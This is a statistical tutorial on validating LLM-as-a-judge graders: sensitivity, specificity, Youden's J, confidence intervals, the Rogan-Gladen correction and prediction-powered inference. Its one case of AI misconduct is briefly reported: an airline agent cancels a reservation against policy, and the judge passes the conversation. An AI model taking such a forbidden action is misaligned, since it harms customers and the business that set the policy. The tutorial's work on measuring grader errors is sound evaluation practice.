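# Measuring an LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels

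## What a comparison of judge verdicts with human labels measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output. Given a task, the other model's answer or transcript, and grading instructions, it returns a verdict, which here is always pass or fail. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. But judges make mistakes, and the share of outputs a judge passes can differ greatly from the share a careful person would pass. To measure the difference, an evaluator has people label some of the same outputs and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

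Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, made such a comparison for customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to a simulated airline or retail customer and can change records in a database. A judge built on the small model gpt-4.1-mini read 2,160 conversations and passed about 96% of them. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Weighted to represent all 2,160, their labels imply that about 57% were handled correctly. In one conversation that the judge passed, the exchange was smooth and courteous, but the agent cancelled a customer's reservation when airline policy required it to refuse.

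Each conversation and the request behind it make up one *item*. The 2,160 conversations form the *evaluation set*, the items whose pass rate the evaluator wants to know. The 120 with both a human label and a judge verdict form the *anchor set*. "Anchor" has an unrelated meaning in head-to-head comparisons, where *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the single baseline model against which a benchmark compares all the others. The *true rate*, θ, is the share of the evaluation set that humans would pass, and the *judged rate*, p, is the share that the judge passes.

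Running the judge a second time can't replace an anchor set, because it measures only the judge's consistency. Im's judge graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, and that verdict was usually a pass.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Every anchor item falls into one of four cells, according to the human label and the judge's verdict. The resulting table is the *confusion matrix*. For Im's judge, with each cell as a share of all conversations, it looks like this:

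| | Human label: pass | Human label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | true pass, 0.550 | false pass, 0.399 |
| **Judge: fail** | false fail, 0.018 | true fail, 0.033 |
| **Total** | 0.568 | 0.432 |

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of human-labelled passes that the judge also passes, which here is 0.550 / 0.568 = 0.968. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of human-labelled failures that the judge also fails, which is 0.033 / 0.432 = 0.076. The "false-pass rate" of 39.9% that Im reports is a share of all conversations, so it does not mean that the judge catches most failures. The judge passed 92% of the conversations that humans failed.

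*Youden's J* combines the two shares:

J = Se + Sp − 1

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed J as an objective way to rate medical tests that only partly separate the sick from the healthy. It can also be written as Se − (1 − Sp), the chance that a good item passes minus the chance that a bad item passes. If the two chances are equal, J is 0 and the verdict carries no information about the item. A perfect judge has J = 1. If J is negative, bad items pass more often than good ones, and reversing every verdict would make the judge useful. Im's judge has a J of about 0.04.

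Sensitivity and specificity depend on which class is called positive. Here the positive class is always "pass", but many safety evaluations treat a violation as positive. Their convention swaps the two values, so sensitivity becomes the share of human-labeled failures that the judge also fails. J stays the same because it depends only on the sum of the two.

A judge's Se and Sp are measured on particular items and can change when the items change. For example, an invented judge might have an Se and Sp of 0.95 on easy items, but an Se of 0.60 and an Sp of 0.70 on hard ones. If half of the true passes and half of the true failures in an evaluation set are easy and the rest are hard, the judge's overall Se is 0.775, its overall Sp is 0.825 and its J is 0.60. The rest of the arithmetic below uses the same mix of easy and hard items.

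### Precision and raw agreement

Se and Sp condition on the human label, so each is a share of a column in the table. Precision is the fraction of the judge's passes that humans would also pass. It conditions on the verdict, which makes it a share of a row, and it depends heavily on the true rate. If humans would pass half the items, the invented judge has a precision of 0.82. If they would pass one item in ten, its precision falls to 0.33 with the same Se and Sp, because there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake.

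*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reports a human check of 225 answers that its judge had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect. The human reviewers rejected 22 of the first group and accepted 9 of the second, so the judge's precision was 203 / 225, or 0.90. The raw counts don't give sensitivity and specificity for the full set of answers, because the auditors chose the even split between the two groups. Calculated from those counts, sensitivity would be 203 / 212, or 0.96, and specificity 216 / 238, or 0.91. If the judge had passed only 20% of all answers, the same audit would imply a sensitivity of about 0.85 and a specificity of about 0.98.

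Raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict, is easier to compute but also easier to misread. Suppose an anchor set holds 95 passes and 5 failures, and the judge passes everything. It agrees with the humans on 95 of the 100 items, but its Se is 1, its Sp is 0, and its J is 0. Its judged rate would be 100% for any model, which is the extreme case that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the problem.

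The same problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) describes how Sergeant John Finley of the United States issued tornado forecasts and claimed that 96.6% of them were correct. Gilbert pointed out that year that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Yet Finley's forecasts did have some skill. They caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms in 2,752 cases without a tornado, which gives a J of 0.52. Always forecasting "no tornado" has a J of 0, so raw agreement wrongly ranks it above Finley's forecasts.

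LLM judges produce equally odd pairs. Im also had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the 120 labelled conversations, once with the company's policy document in its prompt and once without. (Sol read full transcripts, while the small judge read shortened ones; full transcripts barely changed the small judge's results.) Dividing Im's shares as above gives:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Se | Sp | J | Judged rate (true rate 0.57) |
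|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, no policy | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

These figures are rough because they rest on only 120 labels, but the difference in the first two rows is far too large to be due to chance. One judge passes almost everything and the other fails most of the good work, yet raw agreement does not distinguish them. Im also examined whether the agent had complied with policy. On that question, a rule that always answers "compliant" matched the human labels on 69% of conversations by weight, and none of the judges did better.

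Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct raw agreement for the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each says pass. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that kappa was the most commonly reported measure of agreement, though only 13 of 49 studies reported it. The review also found that 13 of the 49 studies had no human expert take part in validating the judge. The correction can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, the best judge on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

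Kappa does reveal a judge that passes everything, because that judge scores 0, but it still varies with the true pass rate. For the invented judge, kappa is 0.60 when humans would pass half the items and 0.20 when they would pass 95% of them. An evaluator who compared kappas from two anchor sets could conclude that the judge had got worse when only the proportion of passes had changed.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

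The judge's passes come from two sources. Some are good items that it recognises, a share θ × Se of the whole evaluation set. The rest are bad items that it lets through, a share (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp). Adding the two and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = θJ + (1 − Sp)

The judged rate is therefore a linear function of the true rate, with slope J. For a model that never succeeds, the judged rate is 1 − Sp. For Im's small judge the line is almost flat, rising from 0.92 for an agent that never succeeds to 0.97 for a perfect one. At the true rate of 0.568, the identity gives a judged rate of 0.95, close to the 96% of all 2,160 conversations that the judge passed.

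The judged rate p is therefore usually biased. The gap between p and θ equals the false passes minus the false fails, each as a share of all items, and it is zero only when the two cancel. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, whose errors cancel at a true rate of 0.75. The judged rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. Rogan and Gladen (1978) had made the same point about medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, arguing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

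In the last row of the table, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy document gets about a quarter of the conversations wrong, but its judged rate is almost identical to the true rate because its errors in each direction are nearly equal in number and cancel out. An evaluator who checked only the judged rate might call the judge accurate. If the judge had the same Se and Sp on an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time, the judged rate would be 67%.

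The second consequence concerns comparisons. If the judge has the same Se and Sp on two models, the term 1 − Sp drops out when one subtracts their judged rates:

p₁ − p₂ = J(θ₁ − θ₂)

The difference between two judged rates is the true difference multiplied by J. The invented judge turns true rates of 80% and 70% into judged rates of 65.5% and 59.5%, so a difference of ten points becomes six. With Im's small judge, it would be less than half a point. The judged rates stay in the same order as the true rates as long as J is positive, but a smaller difference is harder to detect, so an evaluation needs more items.

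All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, which may not be true. If the weaker model's failures are more plausible, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.60 instead of 0.825, the weaker model's judged rate rises to 66.3%, above the better model's. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a judge can treat agents differently without knowing which one it is grading, because different agents produce different kinds of transcript. They also prove that if an evaluator corrects the agents' scores with one shared pair of error rates, the ranking reverses exactly when the bias in favour of the weaker agent exceeds the true difference.

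### Choosing a judge by J

J is the slope of the line, so it is a natural measure for choosing between judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) argues for this use of J and recommends reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of Se and Sp. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges as J does, and a score of 0.5 means no information. Its criteria are that a measure should not change with the proportion of passes in the anchor set, should not depend on which class is positive, and should count errors in both classes. Precision depends on both the proportion of passes and the choice of positive class. So does F1, a common average of precision and sensitivity, which also ignores true negatives.

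Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them safety violations (the positive class). Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable outputs. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on raw agreement, by 0.90 to 0.85, and on F1, but A scores higher on J, by 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases of choosing, from three judges, the one that would best rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. The direction of that result is believable, but the margins are less trustworthy because the simulation drew each judge's two error rates independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. About half of the simulated judges were therefore worse than chance, and few teams choose from such a pool.

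J also hides the direction of the errors. A judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 has the same J as one with Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9, as the textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* notes. But for a model with a true rate of 50%, the first judge reports 60% and the second 40%. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the full confusion matrix alongside J.

Choosing a judge by J also implies a particular trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this trade-off depends on the proportion of positives, so it may not match the user's own. With violations at 8.3%, one missed violation has the same weight in J as eleven false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B and raises 64 more false alarms. That is four false alarms per extra catch, well below eleven, so Judge A has the higher J. A team that uses the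 judge to block individual outputs, and would accept no more than three false alarms per extra catch, should choose Judge B.

Of the things J leaves out, noise matters most for comparing models. J measures how much of a difference between models reaches the judged rate, but not the scatter around that rate. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, with violations at 20%, Judge A flags 25% of violations and 2.5% of acceptable outputs, while Judge B flags 20% of violations and no acceptable outputs. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, and they call A the better judge. That is doubtful, because A's verdicts are noisier. The standard deviation of a single verdict is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of outputs the judge flags, which gives 0.255 for A and 0.196 for B. B has the higher J relative to its noise, so on a limited number of items it would more clearly separate two models with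 violation rates near 20%.

The squared correlation between verdicts and human labels reflects both signal and noise. For pass-or-fail verdicts it equals J²θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.12 for Judge A and 0.17 for Judge B. Unlike J, it changes with the true rate, so it describes a judge in one setting only. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that, in studies combining human labels with judge verdicts, the judge becomes useful at a squared correlation of about 0.4. The invented judge, with its J of 0.60, reaches 0.36 when the true rate is one half.

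## Estimating the two error rates and correcting a judged score

Everything below assumes that the evaluator picked the anchors at random from the evaluation set. Anchors picked another way, such as because they looked difficult, can give the wrong error rates no matter how many there are.

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 anchors for the invented judge, whose real sensitivity and specificity are 0.775 and 0.825. People label the anchors, and the sample happens to contain 100 passes and 100 failures:

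| | Human label: pass | Human label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 78 | 17 |
| **Judge: fail** | 22 | 83 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 |

The estimates are Se = 0.78, Sp = 0.83 and J = 0.61. They are close to the real values, but the evaluator can't know that. A different set of 200 anchors would have given different estimates, so each estimate needs a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method whose ranges would include the real value in about 95% of repeated samples.

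### Intervals for Se, Sp and J

The simplest interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is the observed share x̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(x̂(1 − x̂)/n), where n is the number of items. This interval is unreliable when n is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. If the judge correctly fails all 10 true failures, the standard error is zero and the interval is the single value 1, even though 10 items are too few to show that the judge catches every true failure.

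The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by putting the unknown true share x into the standard error in place of the observed one. It contains every x for which

|x̂ − x| ≤ z√(x(1 − x)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in x, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[x̂ + z²/2n ± z√(x̂(1 − x̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is slightly nearer to one half than x̂ is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this shift helps keep the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending past 0 or 1. For 10 correct verdicts out of 10, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1. For the 200 anchors, it runs from 0.69 to 0.85 for Se and from 0.74 to 0.89 for Sp.

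J is the sum of two proportions (minus 1) that come from different items, so their variances add. With m₁ true passes and m₀ true failures among the anchors, the standard error of J is

√(Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀)

The standard error here is 0.056, so J lies between about 0.50 and 0.72. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) advises evaluators to report all three figures with intervals, and computes the interval for J with a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, recalculates J for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. One of Fiedler's judges, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 when it graded a small model's answers to biology questions. The interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so that judge may have been no better than chance.

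The bootstrap shares a weakness with the Wald interval. If the judge was right on all ten items, it is right in every resample too, so the interval has zero width. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles such cases by drawing each error rate from a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion estimated from a count. An observed sensitivity of 1 then still has some uncertainty.

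Each rate depends only on the items in its own class. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain what a classifier is meant to detect. If the classifier detects 88% of those 300, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 0.838 to 0.912. The correct sample size for this interval is 300, and using 2,000 instead would make it less than half as wide.

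This matters most when one class is rare. If a model succeeds on only 5% of its tasks, 200 random anchors will contain about 10 true passes. If the judge passes 8 of those 10, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.94, and the 190 failures do not narrow that interval. If specificity is still 0.83, the 10 true passes account for about 96% of the variance of J. A claim to have validated a judge "on 200 human labels" is therefore incomplete without the number in each class.

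### Anchors that share a task, and anchors used for tuning

These formulas also require the anchors to be independent, and anchors from the same task or document often aren't. If a judge misreads one airline rule, it will probably make the same mistake in every conversation where that rule matters, so five such conversations give less information about its error rates than five unrelated ones. Benchmarks often draw several items from the same source. For example, *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how prompt changes affect judges, takes its 250 relevance items from 50 search topics.

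If each task supplies k anchors, and the judge's errors on two anchors from the same task have correlation r, a standard approximation is that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. Suppose the 100 true failures came from 20 tasks with five outputs each, and r is 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the 100 failures carry as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the standard error of Sp rises from 0.038 to 0.056.

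The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks or documents and keeps all of their items together. How much difference it makes varies a great deal:

- In *JudgeSense*, resampling whole source records changed none of the conclusions.
- *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, compares 1,200 pairs of proposals drawn from 200 groups. Resampling the groups made its intervals 11% to 27% wider.
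- *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) ran repeated trials of the same games with the same prompts. There the cluster intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals.

None of these three measured a judge's sensitivity or specificity, but the statistical problem is the same. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies, so it is safer to always record each anchor's task and resample by task.

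A judge's error rates will look better on the items used to tune its prompt than on new items. Developers usually revise the prompt until the judge's verdicts match a set of human labels, so the final version fits those items, including their quirks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports revising a judge prompt about 50 times against human reviews, which raised Cohen's kappa from 0.37 to 0.55. Some of that gain was surely real, because revisions were also checked on additional items. But kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so choosing the prompt with the best score would also have favored lucky runs. If 50 equally good prompts were each scored on a separate set of 200 anchors, with a standard error of 0.056 for J, the best score would overstate J by roughly 0.13. Scoring them all on the same anchors would reduce this overestimate but not eliminate it.

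Items used to tune the judge's prompt therefore can't also serve as anchors. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge prompt on 540 labelled items and checked the final version on 108 others. The split should also keep related items together. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) divides its data by article or conversation, so that no source text appears on both sides. Labelled items that appear as examples in the judge's prompt should also be left out of the anchor set, though a couple of them in a large set do little harm. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, found two such items among 201, and leaving them out changed the judge's F1 score only from 0.904 to 0.902.

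### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who has estimates of p, Se and Sp can solve the earlier equation, p = θJ + (1 − Sp), for θ:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 more items from the evaluation set and passes 950, so p = 0.475. Then p + Sp − 1 is 0.305, and dividing by J = 0.61 gives a true rate of 0.50.

The corrected score can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It is below 0 when p is smaller than 1 − Sp, and above 1 when p is larger than Se. With exact error rates, only chance variation in p could cause this, but errors in the estimated rates also cause it.

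Ravikumar's audit, for example, measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in the catalogue. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each title with eight catalogue entries, and one person labelled 201 of the titles. On the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge marked between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's titles as outside the catalogue, but after the correction three of the four rates were below zero.

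If "in the catalogue" counts as a pass, the audit's error figures imply that the judge wrongly rejected 1 of the 40 labelled film titles that were in the catalogue, so its sensitivity is 0.975. For three of the models, it accepted more than 97.5% of the titles, so the corrected share in the catalogue came out above 1 and the share outside it below 0. Ravikumar blames these negative rates on the small number of labels behind the specificity, but specificity doesn't affect whether the rates are negative as long as J is positive. The labels are still too few to estimate specificity well. Only three of the labelled titles were outside the catalogue, and even if the judge gets all three right, the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1.

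A single verdict among 40 therefore decided the sign. The 95% interval for the share of good titles that the judge wrongly rejects runs from about 0.4% to 13%, far too wide for correcting a rate of 1% or 2%. Ravikumar had also selected the labelled titles partly based on the judge's verdicts, which can distort both error rates. The audit sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. On its catalogue of toys, with 37 labelled titles inside and 41 outside, the correction worked normally, changing a range of 49–61% to 44–65%.

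Software often hides this failure. For example, the code that Lee and colleagues published replaces corrected values below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. A corrected rate of exactly 0% or 100% is therefore a reason to check the counts.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has three uncertain ingredients, p, Se and Sp. The delta method approximates its variance by asking how far θ moves when each ingredient moves slightly. Differentiating the formula gives 1/J for p, (1 − θ)/J for Sp and −θ/J for Se. The three estimates come from different items, so their errors are independent, and the variance is the sum of each ingredient's variance times the square of its derivative:

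Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged items. For the example, the standard error is 0.049 and the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 9.7 percentage points. The three ingredients contribute as follows:

| Ingredient | Items behind it | Share of the variance | Interval if it were the only source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged rate p | 2,000 judged items | 14% | ± 3.6 points |
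| Specificity | 100 true failures | 39% | ± 6.0 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 true passes | 47% | ± 6.7 points |

Judging more items shrinks only the first row. With 20,000 judged items, the interval would be ± 9.1 points, and with an unlimited number it would still be ± 9.0. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, call this limit the calibration floor. Only more anchors or a better judge can lower it. Doubling the anchors to 400, with 2,000 judged items as before, would narrow the interval to ± 7.3 points.

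An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 47.5% plus or minus 2.2 points. That interval is much narrower, but its upper limit of 49.7% is just below the true rate of 50%.

Dividing by J makes every error larger, so the corrected estimate can be less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner, in veterinary epidemiology, that the corrected estimate sometimes has the larger mean squared error. This happens in the example above. The raw judged rate is 2.5 points too low and has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it typically misses by about 2.7 points, while the corrected rate typically misses by 4.9. The raw rate is closer only because the judge's errors nearly cancel at a true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 20%, the same judge's raw rate would be 29%.

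The variance formula is an approximation for large samples, and Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version for smaller ones. Before computing the rates, they add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of anchors, and about two passes and two failures to the judged items. They also move the centre of the interval slightly. For the example, their method gives an interval of 40.2% to 59.9%, nearly the same as the simple formula gives.

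They tested this interval in a simulation. The judge had Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, and each run used 200 anchors, half from each class, and 1,000 judged items. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1, with 10,000 runs for each. Their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates. The ordinary interval around the raw judged rate almost never contained the true rate at all but a few of them.

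The simulated judge had the same error rates on the anchors as on the judged items, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption that these rates match. A second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Lee and colleagues took a random tenth of the labelled pairs as anchors, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and estimated the win rates of six models over 100 random splits. The intervals covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

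When items come in groups, a bootstrap can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled 82 whole papers to get a new judged rate, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. The binomial draws treat the labelled pairs as independent, so the interval is somewhat too narrow if several of those pairs came from the same paper.

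### Dividing the anchors between passes and failures

The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of anchors between the two classes. Lee and colleagues give this rule:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)√((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

The evaluator should label more items from the class that is more common and from the class on which the judge errs more often. Since Se and Sp are unknown at the start, the paper suggests estimating them from a pilot of about 10 items per class. In the paper's simulation, this rule gave shorter intervals than an even split.

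For the 200 anchors above, it gives 99 failures and 101 passes, so there is nothing to gain. It makes more difference for the judge in their simulation. Suppose that judge grades a model with a true rate of 25%, and the number of judged items is unlimited:

| How the evaluator divides 200 anchors | True failures | True passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 100 | 100 | ± 11.5 points |
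| By the rule of Lee and colleagues | 136 | 64 | ± 10.1 points |
| By the exact optimum | 164 | 36 | ± 9.7 points |
| At random (on average) | 150 | 50 | ± 9.8 points |

Lee and colleagues derived their rule for judges whose error rates are small, and it uses p in place of θ. In this case p is 45%, well above the true rate, so the rule asks for too many passes. The exact optimum, which Choi and colleagues give, is

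m₁ : m₀ = θ√(Se(1 − Se)) : (1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp))

The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. As Choi and colleagues point out, nobody knows an item's class until a person has labelled it. To collect 100 true passes from this model, an evaluator would have to label about 400 items and then leave out 200 of the failures. A random sample needs no such screening, and here it comes within a fraction of a point of the optimum. This is because the two square roots in the exact formula are similar in size unless the judge is much more reliable on one class than on the other, so the optimal ratio is close to θ : (1 − θ), which a random sample has anyway. A deliberate division makes most sense for an evaluator who already has labelled items from both classes.

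### Prediction-powered inference

In the worked example, combining 200 human labels with 2,000 judge verdicts gave an interval of ± 9.7 points. The human labels alone would have given a narrower interval, since 100 passes in a random sample of 200 give an estimate of 50% ± 6.9 points. The corrected interval is as wide as one from only 103 human labels without the judge.

This is because the correction uses the anchors only to estimate how often the judge errs within each class. It doesn't use the proportion of anchors that were passes, here one half, although in a random sample that proportion is direct evidence about θ.

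Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judged pass rate on the evaluation set and adds a correction from the anchors. The correction is the average of the human label minus the judge's verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. In the example, people passed 100 of the 200 anchors and the judge passed 95, so the correction is 5/200 = 0.025. Adding this to the judged rate of 0.475 gives an estimate of 0.50.

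PPI++ is a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

θ̂ = (human pass rate on the anchors) + λ × (judged rate on the evaluation set − judged rate on the anchors)

The bracket after λ corrects for anchors that happen to be better or worse than average. If the judge passes more of the evaluation set than of the anchors, the anchors were probably worse than average, and the formula adjusts the human pass rate upward. The bracket is zero on average, whatever the judge's biases are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a bad judge.

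Setting λ to 0 gives the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction has the same form, with λ = 1/J. All four methods are thus choices of one number:

| Method | λ in the example | 95% interval | Estimate if p had been 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ± 6.9 points | 50.0% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.56 | ± 5.6 points | 51.4% |
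| PPI | 1 | ± 6.5 points | 52.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.64 | ± 9.7 points | 54.1% |

The last column shows how much the judge affects each method's estimate. With λ = 1.64, a chance change of 2.5 points in the judged rate changes the estimate by 4.1 points.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this order is general. For pass-or-fail labels, random anchors and large samples, the Rogan-Gladen correction has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance that any regular estimator can achieve. This minimum is the variance of a weighted average of the human pass rate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with more weight on the more precise of the two. In the example, the human pass rate gets 66% of the weight and the Rogan-Gladen estimate gets 34%.

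The methods differ most for weak judges. As J approaches 0, 1/J grows without limit, while the best λ for PPI++ shrinks to 0, which leaves an estimate based only on the human labels. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with Se = Sp = 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 human labels as anchors and two judges whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen (nearly the whole range from 0 to 1), 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. They don't report the width for human labels alone, but the standard formula gives about 0.23 to 0.26. With judges this weak and so few labels, even PPI++ gave intervals no narrower than those from human labels alone.

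The comparison depends on the anchors being chosen at random. If the share of passes among the anchors differs from the share in the evaluation set, PPI becomes biased, but Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

PPI++ also has trouble with very small samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the best λ from the same few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when labels are very scarce, and its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. That minimum is low, since 15 labels alone give an interval of about ± 25 points.

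For small samples, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose estimating θ, Se and Sp together by maximum likelihood while restricting Se and Sp to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This restriction adds a small bias but reduces variance. In their tests, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

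### When a judge is worth having

Shen and colleagues also give a convenient formula for the variance of PPI++. With m anchors and n judged items, it is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − r² × n/(n + m)]

where r² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The first part is the variance of the human labels alone, and the bracket is the saving from the judge. In the example r² is 0.37, so the variance falls by 34%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends expressing such gains as an effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same interval without a judge. Here it is about 303, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts are worth roughly 100 extra human labels.

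The Rogan-Gladen correction has to meet a much higher standard before it beats the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition for a judge with Se = Sp = q, random anchors and an unlimited number of judged items:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

The left side is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the condition can hold only if q is at least ½ + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854. At exactly that value, it holds only for a true rate of 50%. For a judge with q = 0.9, it holds for true rates between 17% and 83%, and with q = 0.95, between 6% and 94%.

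When Se and Sp differ, the equivalent condition from the variance formula is that r² must be at least one half. The judge in the example has an r² of 0.37, well below that.

The Rogan-Gladen correction seems to save human labels with few real judges. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and model. The correction would need fewer human labels than direct human grading for the same precision in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. These figures favor the judge because they assume unlimited free verdicts and the optimal division of anchors, and leave out the cost of finding items of each class.

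Raw agreement again poorly predicted how useful the anchors were. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and weak model, and 100 anchors were as useful as 145 ordinary human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but 100 anchors were only as useful as 25 ordinary labels. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would be right nearly as often.

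Choi and colleagues also included the cost of the judge's verdicts. For each of the six successful pairs, they calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money. The thresholds ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label and were highest for the pairs that had barely met the condition. PPI++ would have done better in this comparison because, with a well-chosen weight and enough labels, it does no worse than using the human labels alone, though the evaluator would still have to pay for the verdicts.

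## Why the error rates depend on which items are labelled

A random sample of the evaluation set has roughly the same mix of items as the set itself, but many anchor sets aren't random samples. An evaluator may reuse labels from an older benchmark or from another model's outputs, or may give people only the items they can grade quickly. The same judge with the same prompt can then have very different sensitivity and specificity on the anchors than on the evaluation set.

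### Two weighted averages

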